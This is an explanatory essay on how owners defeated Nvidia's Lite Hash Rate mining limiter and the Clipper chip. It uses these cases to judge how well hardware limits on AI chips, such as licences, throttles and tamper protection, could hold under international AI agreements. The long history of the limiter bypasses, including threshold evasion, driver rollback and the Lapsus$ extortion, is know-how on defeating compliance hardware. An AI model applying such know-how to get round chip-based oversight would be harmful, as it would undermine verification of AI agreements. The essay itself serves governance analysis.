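# Nvidia's Mining Limiter and the Clipper Chip: Two Defeated Hardware Restrictions and What They Suggest for Limits on AI Chips

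## What is a hardware restriction that works against the device's owner?

In 2021 Nvidia, the largest designer of graphics cards, began selling cards that slowed down when their owners used them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which meant earning coins by repeating one calculation millions of times a second. Nvidia intended this feature, called Lite Hash Rate, to steer the cards towards people who play video games. In 1993 the US government had proposed the Clipper chip, a telephone component developed by the National Security Agency. The chip encrypted its user's calls, and with each call it sent an encrypted copy of the key, which government agencies with legal authority could use to recover the conversation. Users could get around both restrictions. Programmers restored the lost mining speed in stages, and in 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed how to use the encryption of a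 Clipper-family chip without giving the government usable access.

Nvidia's mining limiter and the Clipper chip are both hardware restrictions, meaning limits built into a device to stop its owner from doing something the owner wants to do. A miner wants to run a graphics card at full speed, and a caller wants a conversation that no third party, including the government, can listen to.

A hardware restriction of this kind has to hold against the device's owner, whereas most computer security protects the owner from strangers. Someone who attacks a bank's server works from a distance, has a single target, and leaves failed attempts in logs that the bank's staff can read. The owner of a restricted device has it on their desk, can fail any number of times without anyone noticing, and can buy another if an experiment destroys it. The manufacturer can change a device it has already sold only through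 updates, which the owner may decline to install. The owner can therefore keep trying until the device is no longer worth unlocking. For AI chips that comes fairly soon. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) assume a working life of around three years, and count it as a modest advantage for the defender.

Chip designers have little practice building restrictions that work against a device's owner. Work on chip security has mostly protected users' secrets, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, whereas a usage limit implies a threat model (an engineer's account of who will attack, and with what means) in which the users themselves may be the attackers. According to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, designers of commercial security features do not typically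 plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

The same restriction can protect a device's owner and also work against them. The Secure Enclave, a security module in Apple's iPhones, lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run. This deters thieves but also keeps owners from installing applications that Apple has not authorised. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) presents the module as a good example for AI hardware and the Clipper chip as a bad one. Owners presumably have less reason to attack a restriction that benefits them, and the mining limiter did not benefit miners.

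### Four jobs

Whatever its purpose, a hardware restriction has to do four jobs:

1. Recognise the forbidden use, or at least measure use in general.
2. Decide, by some rule or permission, whether the use may go on.
3. Enforce that decision by slowing the device, blocking a function or switching the whole thing off.
4. Protect recognition, decision and enforcement from change by the owner.

The jobs a hardware restriction has to do are easiest to see in an operating licence, a renewable, cryptographically signed permission that a chip needs in order to run. O'Gara and colleagues, following earlier work by Kulp and others, divide a licensing scheme into a meter that counts what the chip does, a licence that sets how much it may do, and a throttle that cuts its performance once the allowance is used up. To protect the scheme, the chip stores keys and identity numbers where the owner cannot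 alter them.

How hard it is to recognise a forbidden use depends on what the designer wants to forbid. Nvidia's limiter had to distinguish mining from gaming, which run on the same circuits. In the Clipper scheme, the receiving chip had to detect when the government's copy of the key was missing. A licence that meters clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, does not have to distinguish between uses because it counts every cycle, but it therefore treats a weather forecast and a forbidden training run alike. If a rule targets only certain uses, owners will try to disguise them as permitted ones, and a rule that disguise cannot defeat will probably have to restrict innocent uses too.

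The connection between detection and enforcement needs protection as well. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes that a throttle could work with any method of detecting misbehaviour, provided that the trigger sent from the detector to the throttle is cryptographically validated and stays inside the same protected part of the system. Otherwise an attacker could interfere with the trigger without touching the detector or the throttle. The paper also assumes that attackers cannot alter the hardware on the chip. Most of the difficulty in restricting a chip's owner lies in making that assumption hold.

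An owner has to defeat only one of these jobs. For a licence, O'Gara and colleagues list forging permissions, reusing old ones, and copying one permission to many chips. They also list meters that undercount, throttles that the owner bypasses, and tampering while the power is off.

### Firmware, signatures and tamper protection

A chip's circuits are fixed at the factory, but much of what a modern device does depends on software. Firmware is software stored on the device that controls its hardware. A driver is software on the host computer that lets programs use the device, in this case the graphics card. Designers like to put parts of a restriction in firmware or the driver so they can correct mistakes after the sale. But the owner can also change this software by installing an older or modified version. The driver is easier to change because it runs on a computer the owner controls completely.

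Manufacturers respond with digital signatures. The manufacturer keeps a secret number, the private key, and builds the matching public key into every device. It uses the private key to compute a signature for each piece of firmware it releases. The device uses the public key to check that the signature matches the firmware, and changing even one character of the firmware makes the check fail. An owner who reads the public key out of the chip cannot use it to sign modified firmware. With secure boot, a common feature of personal computers, the device starts only if its firmware passes this check.

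A signature proves where software came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the software contains the restriction. If the manufacturer signs a version without the limit, by accident or for internal testing, and that version gets out, every device will accept it as genuine. Old versions with known flaws cause a similar problem, because their signatures remain valid. This is why the security module that CNAS outlines for AI chips would check that firmware is up to date as well as authentic, and why the licences that O'Gara and colleagues describe carry a rising serial number, so that the chip can reject any number lower than the last one it used.

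A signature check depends on the memory that holds the public key and the circuit that makes the comparison. An owner who can rewrite the memory, or force the circuit to report success, does not need to forge a signature. Engineers therefore add physical protection. A tamper-resistant device is hard to interfere with. O'Gara and colleagues describe this protection as raising the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers but not all, and reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker could overcome. A tamper-evident device may be easy to open, but interference leaves lasting traces that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply. Some devices also respond to an intrusion, for instance by erasing the key they need to start.

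Tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects the device and the owner cares about being caught. CNAS considers it possibly sufficient where occasional physical inspections can take place, which was not the case for a graphics card in a private house. CNAS distinguishes three settings: minimally adversarial, where attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery; covertly adversarial, where they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden; and openly adversarial, where they spend heavily and do not care who finds out. Traces on a casing deter covert attackers but not open ones. Tamper resistance helps against both, but some of the tools for defeating it are getting cheaper, according to O'Gara and colleagues. These include scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's design, and focused ion beams, which can alter its wiring.

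### Class breaks

A class break is an attack that, once someone has found it, works on every device of the same design with little extra effort. *Class Breaks* (2017), an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier on his blog Schneier on Security, illustrates this by comparing mechanical locks with the electronic locks used in hotels. A thief who picks a mechanical lock needs skill and time again to open the next door, even if its lock has the same design. An attacker who finds a flaw in the design of an electronic lock can make a key card that opens every door, and if the attacker publishes the software, people with no skill can make the card too.

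An attack counts as a class break only if each additional device takes little extra effort to break. A reader of the essay objected that liquid nitrogen and a hammer will open any padlock, but conceded that the thief must still treat them one at a time. Physical attacks on chips can have the same limit. If unlocking a chip takes a day with an ion beam, unlocking ten thousand takes ten thousand days of machine time. Yet a single physical attack can also produce a class break if it extracts a secret that all the chips share. Designers can reduce that danger by giving each chip its own keys. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest varying the design between chips, so that a successful attack works on only a fraction of them.

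### Why the question matters for AI

Several proposals for international agreements on advanced AI would use the chips themselves to keep the parties within the rules. They would do this with hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of an AI chip, or of the equipment around it, that enforce or verify rules about the chip's use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, and by its tables six include at least one means of limiting the chip directly, such as a cap on the speed of its connections to other chips, a kill switch or a licence. These limits would supplement inspectors and cameras, at least at first. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), inspectors begin with continuous physical access to the chips while the parties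 develop tamper-resistant mechanisms, which would later permit more use of the chips with fewer inspections. The more such a treaty replaces inspectors with mechanisms, the more it depends on how long the mechanisms can withstand attempts to defeat them by the governments that own the chips.

Such restrictions do not have to last forever, because their aim is to give the other parties enough time to act. Breakout time is the time from a state's first overt breach of an agreement until it gains the capability the agreement was meant to prevent. Detection time is the time from the start of a breach until other parties learn of it. They have the whole breakout time to respond to an open breach, but only the time that remains when they discover a secret one, which may be none. A restriction on chips can lengthen breakout time if the violator needs months to undo it, and can shorten detection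 time if undoing it leaves traces. It may do neither if the violator can develop a bypass beforehand on a few chips in a closed laboratory and then apply it to all its chips within days.

Both terms come from nuclear arms control. The 2015 agreement with Iran limited the country's enrichment capacity and uranium stockpile so that, for at least ten years, it would have needed at least one year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that this estimate covered only declared facilities, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use covert ones. The estimate was useful to negotiators but an incomplete measure of the danger. An older International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary defined "detection time" as the maximum time that may elapse between a diversion of nuclear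 material and its detection, which is close to the sense used here. A later IAEA glossary defines it as an estimate of the time available for detection, which inspectors use for planning.

The idea of breakout time has only recently been applied to AI, and its use there is unsettled. *AI Breakout Time* (2026), a LessWrong post, recommends designing a pause in AI development around an estimated breakout time of two to three years, in the hope that the true figure is at least one year. The margin is wide because each advance in AI speeds up the next, whereas a stock of enriched uranium does not help to enrich more. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two countries, the time left to respond to a secret advance shrinks as the pause goes on, because the stock of computing power keeps growing. Limits on chips may also matter less than their advocates hope.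 *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that breakout times could be very short even with limited computing power if a state already has AI systems that can automate AI research.

### Three meanings of "defeated"

Reports that someone has defeated a restriction can refer to three different events. The first is a demonstration, in which a person shows at least once that the device can do the forbidden thing. The method may need a laboratory, take half an hour for each use, or recover only part of what the restriction took away. The second is a tool, meaning a program or a set of instructions that an owner without special skill can use. The third is widespread use, when a large share of the owners who want the forbidden function have it. Widespread use depends on motive as much as on technique, since a person who never mines has no reason to unlock a card. Months or years can separate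 the three events, and a demonstration may never lead to a tool.

What counts as failure depends on what the restriction was for. Nvidia wanted to change how buyers behaved as a group, so a researcher's trick that no miner adopted would have done it little harm. The US government wanted to listen to particular suspects, so a tool that a few careful criminals could obtain would have defeated that purpose, even if ordinary callers left their chips alone. A state that wants to break out of an AI agreement has its own engineers and every reason to keep a bypass secret. A private demonstration is enough if those engineers can repeat it across thousands of the state's own chips. The absence of a published bypass would therefore be weak evidence that such a restriction was still holding.

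## How did Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate limiter work?

Nvidia announced the limiter on 18 February 2021, when shops had almost no new graphics cards to sell. PC Gamer, in *Nvidia officially confirms hash rate limiter for graphics cards*, attributed the shortage to renewed cryptocurrency mining and pandemic supply problems. Resellers pushed prices up further. Nvidia set the starting price of its RTX 3060 at $329, but according to Tom's Hardware's *GeForce RTX 3060 Takes 42% Performance Hit in Mining Operation*, the YouTuber CryptoLeo paid about $830, including shipping, for one before its release.

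Miners could afford such prices because the cards earned them money. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021), an AnandTech article, estimated that an RTX 3090 earned about $15 a day. At that rate, a card bought at its $1,500 list price would pay for itself in 100 days, before electricity costs. Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, so many never reached a shop.

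### Ethash

Ethereum's network accepted a new block of transactions only after a miner found a number, called a nonce, that gave a result below a certain threshold when combined with the block's data and put through a hash function. A hash function turns any input into a random-looking number of fixed length, so miners could find a good nonce only by trying one after another. The network adjusted the threshold to keep blocks coming at regular intervals. A miner's share of the coins therefore depended on their cards' hash rate, the number of guesses they could make per second.

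Ethereum's developers designed Ethash so that memory, rather than calculating power, would limit the hash rate, in order to deny an advantage to chips built only for mining. Companies had already spent billions of dollars improving ordinary memory, so a specialised chip would have little left to gain, according to *Mining algorithms*, a page on Ethereum's website. The defence lasted until 2018, when the Chinese manufacturer Bitmain released a mining chip for Ethash, according to *Ethereum ECCPoW* (2021). Graphics cards, which have very fast memory, remained profitable for mining.

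The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash*, a reference version of the algorithm in code, shows where the memory traffic comes from. Every miner first builds a large table of random-looking data, the dataset. It began at one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) and grew by about eight million bytes every 30,000 blocks. By early 2021 the formula gives about 4.4 billion bytes, far too much for the small, fast memory inside the graphics chip, so the table has to sit in the card's main memory. For each guess the card then does the following:

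1. It hashes the block's data together with the nonce to get 64 bytes, and repeats them to fill a 128-byte working value.
2. It calculates from the working value which 128-byte row of the dataset to read.
3. It reads that row and blends it into the working value.
4. It goes back to step 2 until it has read 64 rows.
5. It compresses the working value to 32 bytes, hashes it with the result of step 1, and compares the outcome with the threshold.

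The location of each read depends on the result of blending in the previous row, so the reads are scattered across the dataset in no predictable order. Each guess takes 64 reads of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes. An RTX 3060 could make 41.5 million guesses a second, which requires reading about 340 billion bytes a second. The card does little calculation between reads and spends most of its time waiting for memory.

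A miner could try to avoid storing the dataset by rebuilding each row as needed. But rebuilding 64 bytes takes 256 look-ups in a smaller table, which is fast enough for checking a single finished answer but too slow for a miner making millions of guesses a second.

This makes Ethash unusually easy to spot. Mining keeps the memory busy for hours without a pause, nearly all the traffic is small reads at random addresses, and the rest of the chip is mostly idle. A game's workload is much more varied, since it loads textures, calculates shapes and lighting, and writes a new picture to memory many times a second. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, judged Ethereum mining easy to distinguish from games and even from other computing work. He had not seen the limiter slow anything else on the RTX 3060.

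### What Nvidia disclosed

Nvidia described the design only briefly. Wuebbling (2021) wrote in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, a post on the company's blog, that the RTX 3060's drivers would "detect specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50 percent. Nvidia also confirmed to AnandTech that its Linux drivers would contain the limit, which mattered because most dedicated miners were thought to use Linux.

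A limit in the driver alone would have been easy for owners to change. The next day Nvidia's spokesman Brian Del Rizzo wrote on Twitter that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". He described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS, the firmware that starts the card. Nvidia had first told PC Gamer that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter". It later narrowed this claim to "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*.

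Nvidia did not apply the limiter to cards it had already sold. Smith and Cutress thought the company had no choice, because the owners of those cards could keep their old drivers.

Nvidia never published which attributes the driver looked for, how the card slowed down, or what the handshake checked. *How is Lite Hash Rate (LHR) of Nvidia implemented* (2021), a question on a question-and-answer site for reverse engineers, received one answer, which its writer called mostly speculative. He guessed that the limiter looked for repeated runs of the hash function. A commenter disagreed, saying that the limiter restricted memory accesses.

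### What outsiders worked out

CryptoLeo's early RTX 3060 started mining Ethereum at about 41.5 MH/s and then slowed, so the limiter seems to have needed some time to detect the calculation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7*, the card ran two other mining calculations he tried, Octopus and Cortex, at full speed and earned about $6.50 a day. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reported that Ethereum Classic, a separate coin with a nearly identical algorithm, did trigger the limiter. The limiter evidently detected Ethash and its close relatives rather than mining in general.

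The limiter may also have looked at the computer around the card. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, said he believed Nvidia was checking whether a card was connected through a very narrow data link (PCIe x1) and whether it had a monitor attached. Miners often put many cards into one computer over narrow links and don't need monitors, whereas a gamer's card normally has a wide link and a monitor.

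Outsiders disagreed about the handshake. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* (2021) noted that Nvidia had encrypted the BIOS of its cards since the previous generation, so owners could load a different official BIOS but not edit one. This suggested that the firmware would hold the restriction in place. In March 2021, Nvidia mistakenly released a driver without the full limiter, and some cards mined at full speed with their firmware unchanged. TechPowerUp, another hardware site, concluded that the limiter had been "purely driver based". Smith disagreed because the driver restored full speed only in some cases, and other checks still slowed the rest.

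The two readings are compatible if the handshake verified that a driver came from Nvidia, while the driver did most of the recognising and slowing of mining. A genuine driver without the limiter would then pass the check. PC Gamer's test of an RTX 3080 Ti, run after Ethereum mining stopped in 2022, supports this view. The card's hash rate on Ethereum Classic rose from 75 MH/s with an old driver to over 103 MH/s with a new one, so changing the driver was enough to lift the limit. The firmware may still have played a part.

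### Three versions

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021 with the first version of the limiter. After the March mistake, Nvidia revised the card. According to Nvidia's release notice, *Metro Exodus Enhanced Edition Game Ready Driver*, the new driver updates the limiter and is required for cards shipped from mid-May 2021. The faulty March driver was older, so it would not run on those cards.

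Smith's educated guess was that Nvidia enforced this with eFuses, tiny links in a chip that the manufacturer can burn out once to record a setting permanently. He supposed that Nvidia had burned one or more of them so that the chip would reject any older BIOS. The newer BIOS would then reject older drivers, and the newer driver would apply the limiter. Nvidia never confirmed this, but the arrangement would resemble the protection on game consoles, which Nvidia had experience with from making the Nintendo Switch's chip.

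Later in May, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, RTX 3070 and RTX 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that shop listings and boxes would label these cards "Lite Hash Rate" or "LHR", because customers knew the same models as unrestricted cards. Smith suspected that the law also required such a label. The RTX 3070 Ti and RTX 3080 Ti launched with the limiter. Miners called this version LHRv2.

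LHRv3 arrived in 2022 on the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB version of the RTX 3080. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) noted that the boxes were still labeled only "LHR", so buyers had to know which models had which version. It is not publicly known what Nvidia changed in the design, but the change had some effect, because the mining program that first restored full speed on the older cards, in May 2022, did not work on these two.

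The table gives hash rates for one card from each version. Different testers measured the rates, which depend on how fast each tester ran the card's memory.

| Card | Limiter | Unlimited | Limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | First version, revised May 2021 | 41.5 MH/s | 20–22 MH/s |
| RTX 3080 Ti | LHRv2 | 108–110 MH/s | 58 MH/s (early test), 77 MH/s (2022) |
| RTX 3080 12 GB | LHRv3 | about 115 MH/s | about 65 MH/s |

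The limited figure for the RTX 3060 and the early one for the RTX 3080 Ti come from Tom's Hardware's *Tests Preview Limits of Nvidia's Crypto-Limited RTX 3060 LHR, RTX 3080 Ti*, which reported results from Chinese testers. The testers also found that the revised RTX 3060 slowed down as soon as it began mining but lost no speed in games. The other RTX 3080 Ti measurements and the limited figure for the 12 GB card come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. The unlimited figure for the 12 GB card is an estimate, scaled up from 104 MH/s at 90 percent of full speed.

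The two limited hash rates for the RTX 3080 Ti very probably differ because the later test used mining software that partly bypassed the limiter. The early rate is close to half of the unlimited rate, as Nvidia had promised, while the later one, 77 MH/s, is about 70 percent of it. By 2022 some mining programs could recover up to 70 percent of full speed on limited cards. Hash rates measured in 2022 therefore understate how strongly the limiter worked when it was new.

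### Nvidia's commercial interest

Wuebbling said the limiter's purpose was to get Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards to gamers. In the same February post, he announced the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), a line of cards without display outputs for professional miners. He argued that the CMP would not reduce the supply of gaming cards because its chips did not meet the specification for a GeForce card.

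The CMP was not obviously a better product for miners. Nvidia rated the fastest of the four models, the 90HX, at 86 MH/s and 320 watts. Smith and Cutress compared it with an RTX 3080 that reached 98 MH/s at 224 watts, and thought the 90HX would make financial sense only at around $600. The comparison is probably too favorable to the RTX 3080, because its figures seem to come from a card tuned for mining, while the 90HX's are Nvidia's rated values.

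Nvidia had another reason to want miners on separate cards. After the mining boom ended in 2018, miners sold so many used cards to gamers that sales of new ones suffered. Gamers have no use for a card that cannot drive a monitor, so used CMPs could not compete with Nvidia's next generation of gaming cards. This also gave miners a reason to avoid CMPs, since they considered resale value when choosing cards. Smith added that mining cards sold for higher prices.

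Nvidia's choice of which cards to limit fits a commercial aim. It never put the limiter on the RTX 3090, and Smith's explanation was that the card's high price gave miners a poorer return, so they wanted it less. Nvidia may also have wanted to help gamers, who could still have benefited from the limiter. Smith and Cutress doubted that the limiter would have a large effect. They did not expect the RTX 3060 to be easier to buy than other cards, and they thought the CMP would have a more lasting effect than the limiter.

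### Guessing a purpose from a pattern

Deciding was the simplest of the four jobs of a hardware restriction for Nvidia. A limited card halved the speed of any calculation that looked like Ethash, whoever the user was, and needed no licence. A student mining Ethash on a gaming computer got half speed, while a warehouse operator mining Octopus on the same model of card got full speed.

The limiter slowed the card down, although outsiders did not know whether it lowered the clock speed or left part of the chip idle. Halving the hash rate doubled the time a card needed to pay for itself, which made limited cards less attractive to miners but not useless. The handshake and, from May 2021, the minimum driver version protected the limiter. Smith and Cutress had worried from the beginning that miners could remove the limit from every RTX 3060 by modifying a single driver, which would be a class break.

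Nvidia's driver could not detect an owner's intentions directly, so it had to infer mining from reads, timing and perhaps the computer's set-up. Intel locks some of its processors against overclocking, which means running them faster than their rated speed. Billy Tallis pointed out, in a comment under the article by Smith and Cutress, that a chip can measure its own speed directly, but that detecting the purpose of a piece of software is a different kind of problem. He expected Nvidia's approach to go badly and compared it to building an antivirus engine into the driver.

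Another reader replied that cryptocurrencies adapt far less easily than viruses. If miners had changed Ethash to escape detection, the rest of the network would have rejected their results. Most participants would have had to adopt a new algorithm together, or the currency would have split in two. Nvidia therefore had a fixed, public target, which few designers of such restrictions can count on. Developers who train AI models, for example, can rearrange their calculations as they like.

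Miners had to read the 64 rows for each guess, but they could choose when to read them, how many guesses to run at once and what other work to mix in, without affecting whether the network accepted the answer. The limiter therefore had to catch every way of running Ethash that was fast enough to be worth using, without slowing games and scientific programs. Nvidia did well at not slowing other programs, at least in Smith's experience, but mining programs later ran Ethash at more than half speed without setting off the limiter.

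## How was the mining limiter bypassed, and how long did each step take?

Nvidia itself released the first software that lifted the limiter. In March 2021 it gave developers and volunteer testers of unfinished Windows versions a driver, numbered 470.05, that lacked part of the code that slowed Ethereum mining. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reported that the driver was meant to let programs in Windows' built-in Linux environment use the graphics card for general calculation. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021) reported that the Japanese site PC Watch had noticed the change by 15 March, 18 days after the RTX 3060 went on sale. With this driver the card went from 25 MH/s to between 45 and 50, according to Notebookcheck.

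Nvidia's own driver had disabled the limiter, without any attack on the card. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", according to a statement reproduced in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. The company withdrew it, but other sites already offered copies, and owners of early cards could go on using it. Some evidently did, because months later NebuTech's *Releases*, the change log of the mining program NBMiner, still included an exception for early RTX 3060s on driver 470.05. The revised cards that Nvidia shipped from mid-May would not run on a driver that old, which closed this route for new buyers only.

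In the days before 15 March, several news stories wrongly claimed that miners had bypassed the RTX 3060's limiter. Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, pointed out that some of these miners were mining Ravencoin rather than Ethereum.

### Seventy percent

Outside programmers made their first real progress on 15 August 2021, when NebuTech released version 39.0 of NBMiner. Nvidia had announced the relabelled LHR cards on 18 May, 89 days earlier. NebuTech promised about 70 percent of a card's unrestricted speed on Windows and Linux in its release notes, *NBMiner v39.0*. NiceHash, another mining-software company, offered a similar partial unlock the same month.

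NBMiner's users could set a target speed as a percentage of what the same card model would reach without the limiter. The developers set the default at 68% because that had proved stable on most computers. Users could earn more with a higher target, but it made the limiter more likely to engage and cut the speed sharply. UNIKO's Hardware reported that the Hong Kong site HKEPC tested NBMiner on an RTX 3080 Ti. The older version ran at about 55 MH/s, and the new one reached 72 MH/s with the target at 69%. At 70%, the driver detected the mining and slowed the card.

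This sharp boundary suggests that the limiter reacted to how intensively a card ran Ethash, and that NBMiner worked by staying just below the trigger. Nvidia may have set the trigger that high to avoid slowing other programs, but it has never explained why. The tool came out on the same day as the demonstration, and owners needed no skill to benefit because NBMiner applied the default to most limited cards automatically.

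Progress on Ethash was then slow for almost nine months. The partly unlocked RTX 3080 Ti that testers used as a baseline in May 2022 still ran at about 75 percent of full speed.

Some developers stopped trying to speed up Ethash and used the idle part of the card instead. The mining program T-Rex ran Ethash at the speed the limiter allowed and used the remaining 30 percent of the card to mine a second currency. Memory limited which currencies could be paired, because each needs its own data on the card, and Ethash's dataset alone took more than 4 GB. White, a computing writer at Digital Trends, noted that the RTX 3060 Ti and RTX 3070 Ti could not mine certain pairs, while the RTX 3080 Ti, with 12 GB, could handle most of them.

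### The theft from Nvidia

In February 2022, hackers reportedly had access to Nvidia's internal systems for two days. A group calling itself Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and said it had taken about a terabyte of data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hackers Threaten to Release Mining-Limiter Killer*, the group said the data included schematics, driver and firmware data, private tools, and "everything about Falcon", a small control processor inside Nvidia's chips.

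Lapsus$ first demanded a firmware update from Nvidia, rather than the usual money. The update was to remove the limiter from every RTX 30-series card, and the group threatened to publish a folder of hardware data if Nvidia refused. "We both know lhr impact mining and gaming", its members wrote, in a message printed in Computing's *Hackers warn Nvidia to open-source their GPU drivers or face data leak*. They then also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source, and set a deadline of that Friday, as Forkast reported. Nvidia said it expected no disruption to its business. It evidently did not give in on the limiter, since it released a driver three months later that strengthened the restriction.

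The group also claimed to have a complete bypass for most limited cards and offered it to makers of mining programs. It asked for $1 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hacker Seeks $1 Million for LHR Ethereum Bypass*. Digital Trends quoted the group's boast that a method that did not require replacing a card's firmware meant "big money for any miner developer". Tom's Hardware doubted that the group had a working bypass, because it would then have had little reason to ask Nvidia to remove the limiter. Lapsus$ seems never to have published a complete bypass. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* speculated that the police had arrested its members, apparently teenagers, before they could.

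Doubt was reasonable because a fake unlocker had circulated the week before. HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak* mentions it in passing as "malware infested". Miners were easy targets because they had wanted a working unlocker for a year.

### The full unlock

On 7 May 2022, NiceHash announced that its QuickMiner program could restore the full speed of most of the limited cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). The announcement came 436 days after the RTX 3060 went on sale and 354 days after the relabelling.

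The Polish site Benchmark.pl tested the claim on an RTX 3080 Ti and measured 117 MH/s, up from 85 to 88, a gain of about a third. Tom's Hardware reached 108 to 110 MH/s on its own card. NiceHash had advertised 120 MH/s for this model, but Tom's Hardware was unwilling to push the memory that hard because it was already running at 108 degrees Celsius. PC Gamer cited a couple of commenters whose RTX 3060 cards had gained nothing.

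The first release was untested pre-release software that ran only on Windows and unlocked only Ethash. It did not work on the two cards with the third version of the limiter (LHRv3), the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080. Competitors removed most of these limits within days. NebuTech's version 41.0 offered a full unlock on both Windows and Linux. Its version 41.5 added another currency, Ergo, and recovered 90 percent of full speed on the two LHRv3 cards.

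*NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* (Harmer, 2022) reported on 19 May that NiceHash had matched the 90 percent. A Tom's Hardware reader complained that NebuTech had reached it more than a week earlier. Nvidia had introduced LHRv3 at the beginning of 2022, so the limiter held for less than five months.

Headlines calling the limiter "fully bypassed" were therefore right about the second version but slightly wrong about the third. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Lite Hash Rate* described a full unlock of LHRv3 as only a matter of time, but NebuTech claimed no more than 90 percent in its later release notes.

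### Did the stolen data help?

NiceHash did not publish its method. Mann presumed in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* that the company wanted to stop Nvidia from fixing the flaw.

The case for a connection with the theft rests on timing. Lapsus$ had published part of the stolen data, an 18.8 GB archive that unpacked to more than 400,000 files, most of them source code according to TechPowerUp. Roughly ten weeks later, after almost nine months near 70 percent, NiceHash and NebuTech both reached 100 percent within days of each other. TweakTown's *NVIDIA LHR crypto mining gimp has been unlocked, for Linux at least* called this suspicious and raised the possibility that the two teams were in contact or that Nvidia had helped them, but offered no evidence for either.

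Developers could also have unlocked the cards without the stolen files. Once NiceHash had released its program, competitors could take it apart and copy it. Other developers were also getting close to a full unlock. A reader of Tom's Hardware wrote in May 2022 that T-Rex already gave him 95 MH/s on an RTX 3080 Ti, well above 70 percent, and that its developers were working on a complete bypass. Nobody seems to have shown that either unlock used stolen code, or that the published files covered the limiter. The theft may well have helped, but the only evidence is the timing.

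NebuTech's release notes contain some hints about how its unlock worked. Users had to run the program with administrator rights, which give a program power over the rest of the computer. The developers had tested it on two Nvidia drivers and warned of trouble with others. This would fit a program that interfered with the running driver and left the card's firmware unchanged, but NebuTech did not say whether it worked this way.

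### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia responded on 24 May, 17 days after NiceHash's announcement, with driver 512.95, which included improvements for several games and cut Ethereum mining back to about half speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Latest Driver Update Tackles Cryptomining Crack* predicted that dedicated miners would keep the previous driver. The next day, the mining-software company Kryptex told its customers to do so in *Do not update your Nvidia driver* (2022), which gave instructions for removing the new driver and installing version 512.15.

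The new driver seems to have resisted the unlock, at least for a while. When NebuTech released version 42.2 of NBMiner, it warned that the unlock had stopped working as of driver 512.95 on Windows and the 515 series on Linux. That version instead extended the unlock to more of the older drivers. Nvidia had repaired the limiter but could not make owners install the new driver. Miners who also played games had some reason to update, and that reason would have grown with each new game, but the owner of a warehouse full of mining cards had none.

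The table lists the steps. The dates for driver 470.05 and the LHRv3 unlock are the dates of news reports, so the events happened slightly earlier.

| Step | Date | Days since RTX 3060 launch | Days since May 2021 relabelling | Share of full speed | Cards covered | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 470.05 | 15 March 2021 | 18 | (before it) | 100%, in some configurations | First RTX 3060 | Nvidia, by mistake |
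| Partial unlock | 15 August 2021 | 171 | 89 | about 70% | Limited RTX 30-series cards then on sale | NebuTech; NiceHash the same month |
| Second currency on the idle part | Before May 2022 | not known | not known | about 70%, plus the second currency | Cards with enough memory | T-Rex |
| Full unlock | 7 May 2022 | 436 | 354 | 100% | All limited cards except the two with LHRv3 | NiceHash, then NebuTech and Kryptex |
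| LHRv3 unlock | 19 May 2022 | 448 | 366 | 90% | RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12 GB | NebuTech, then NiceHash |
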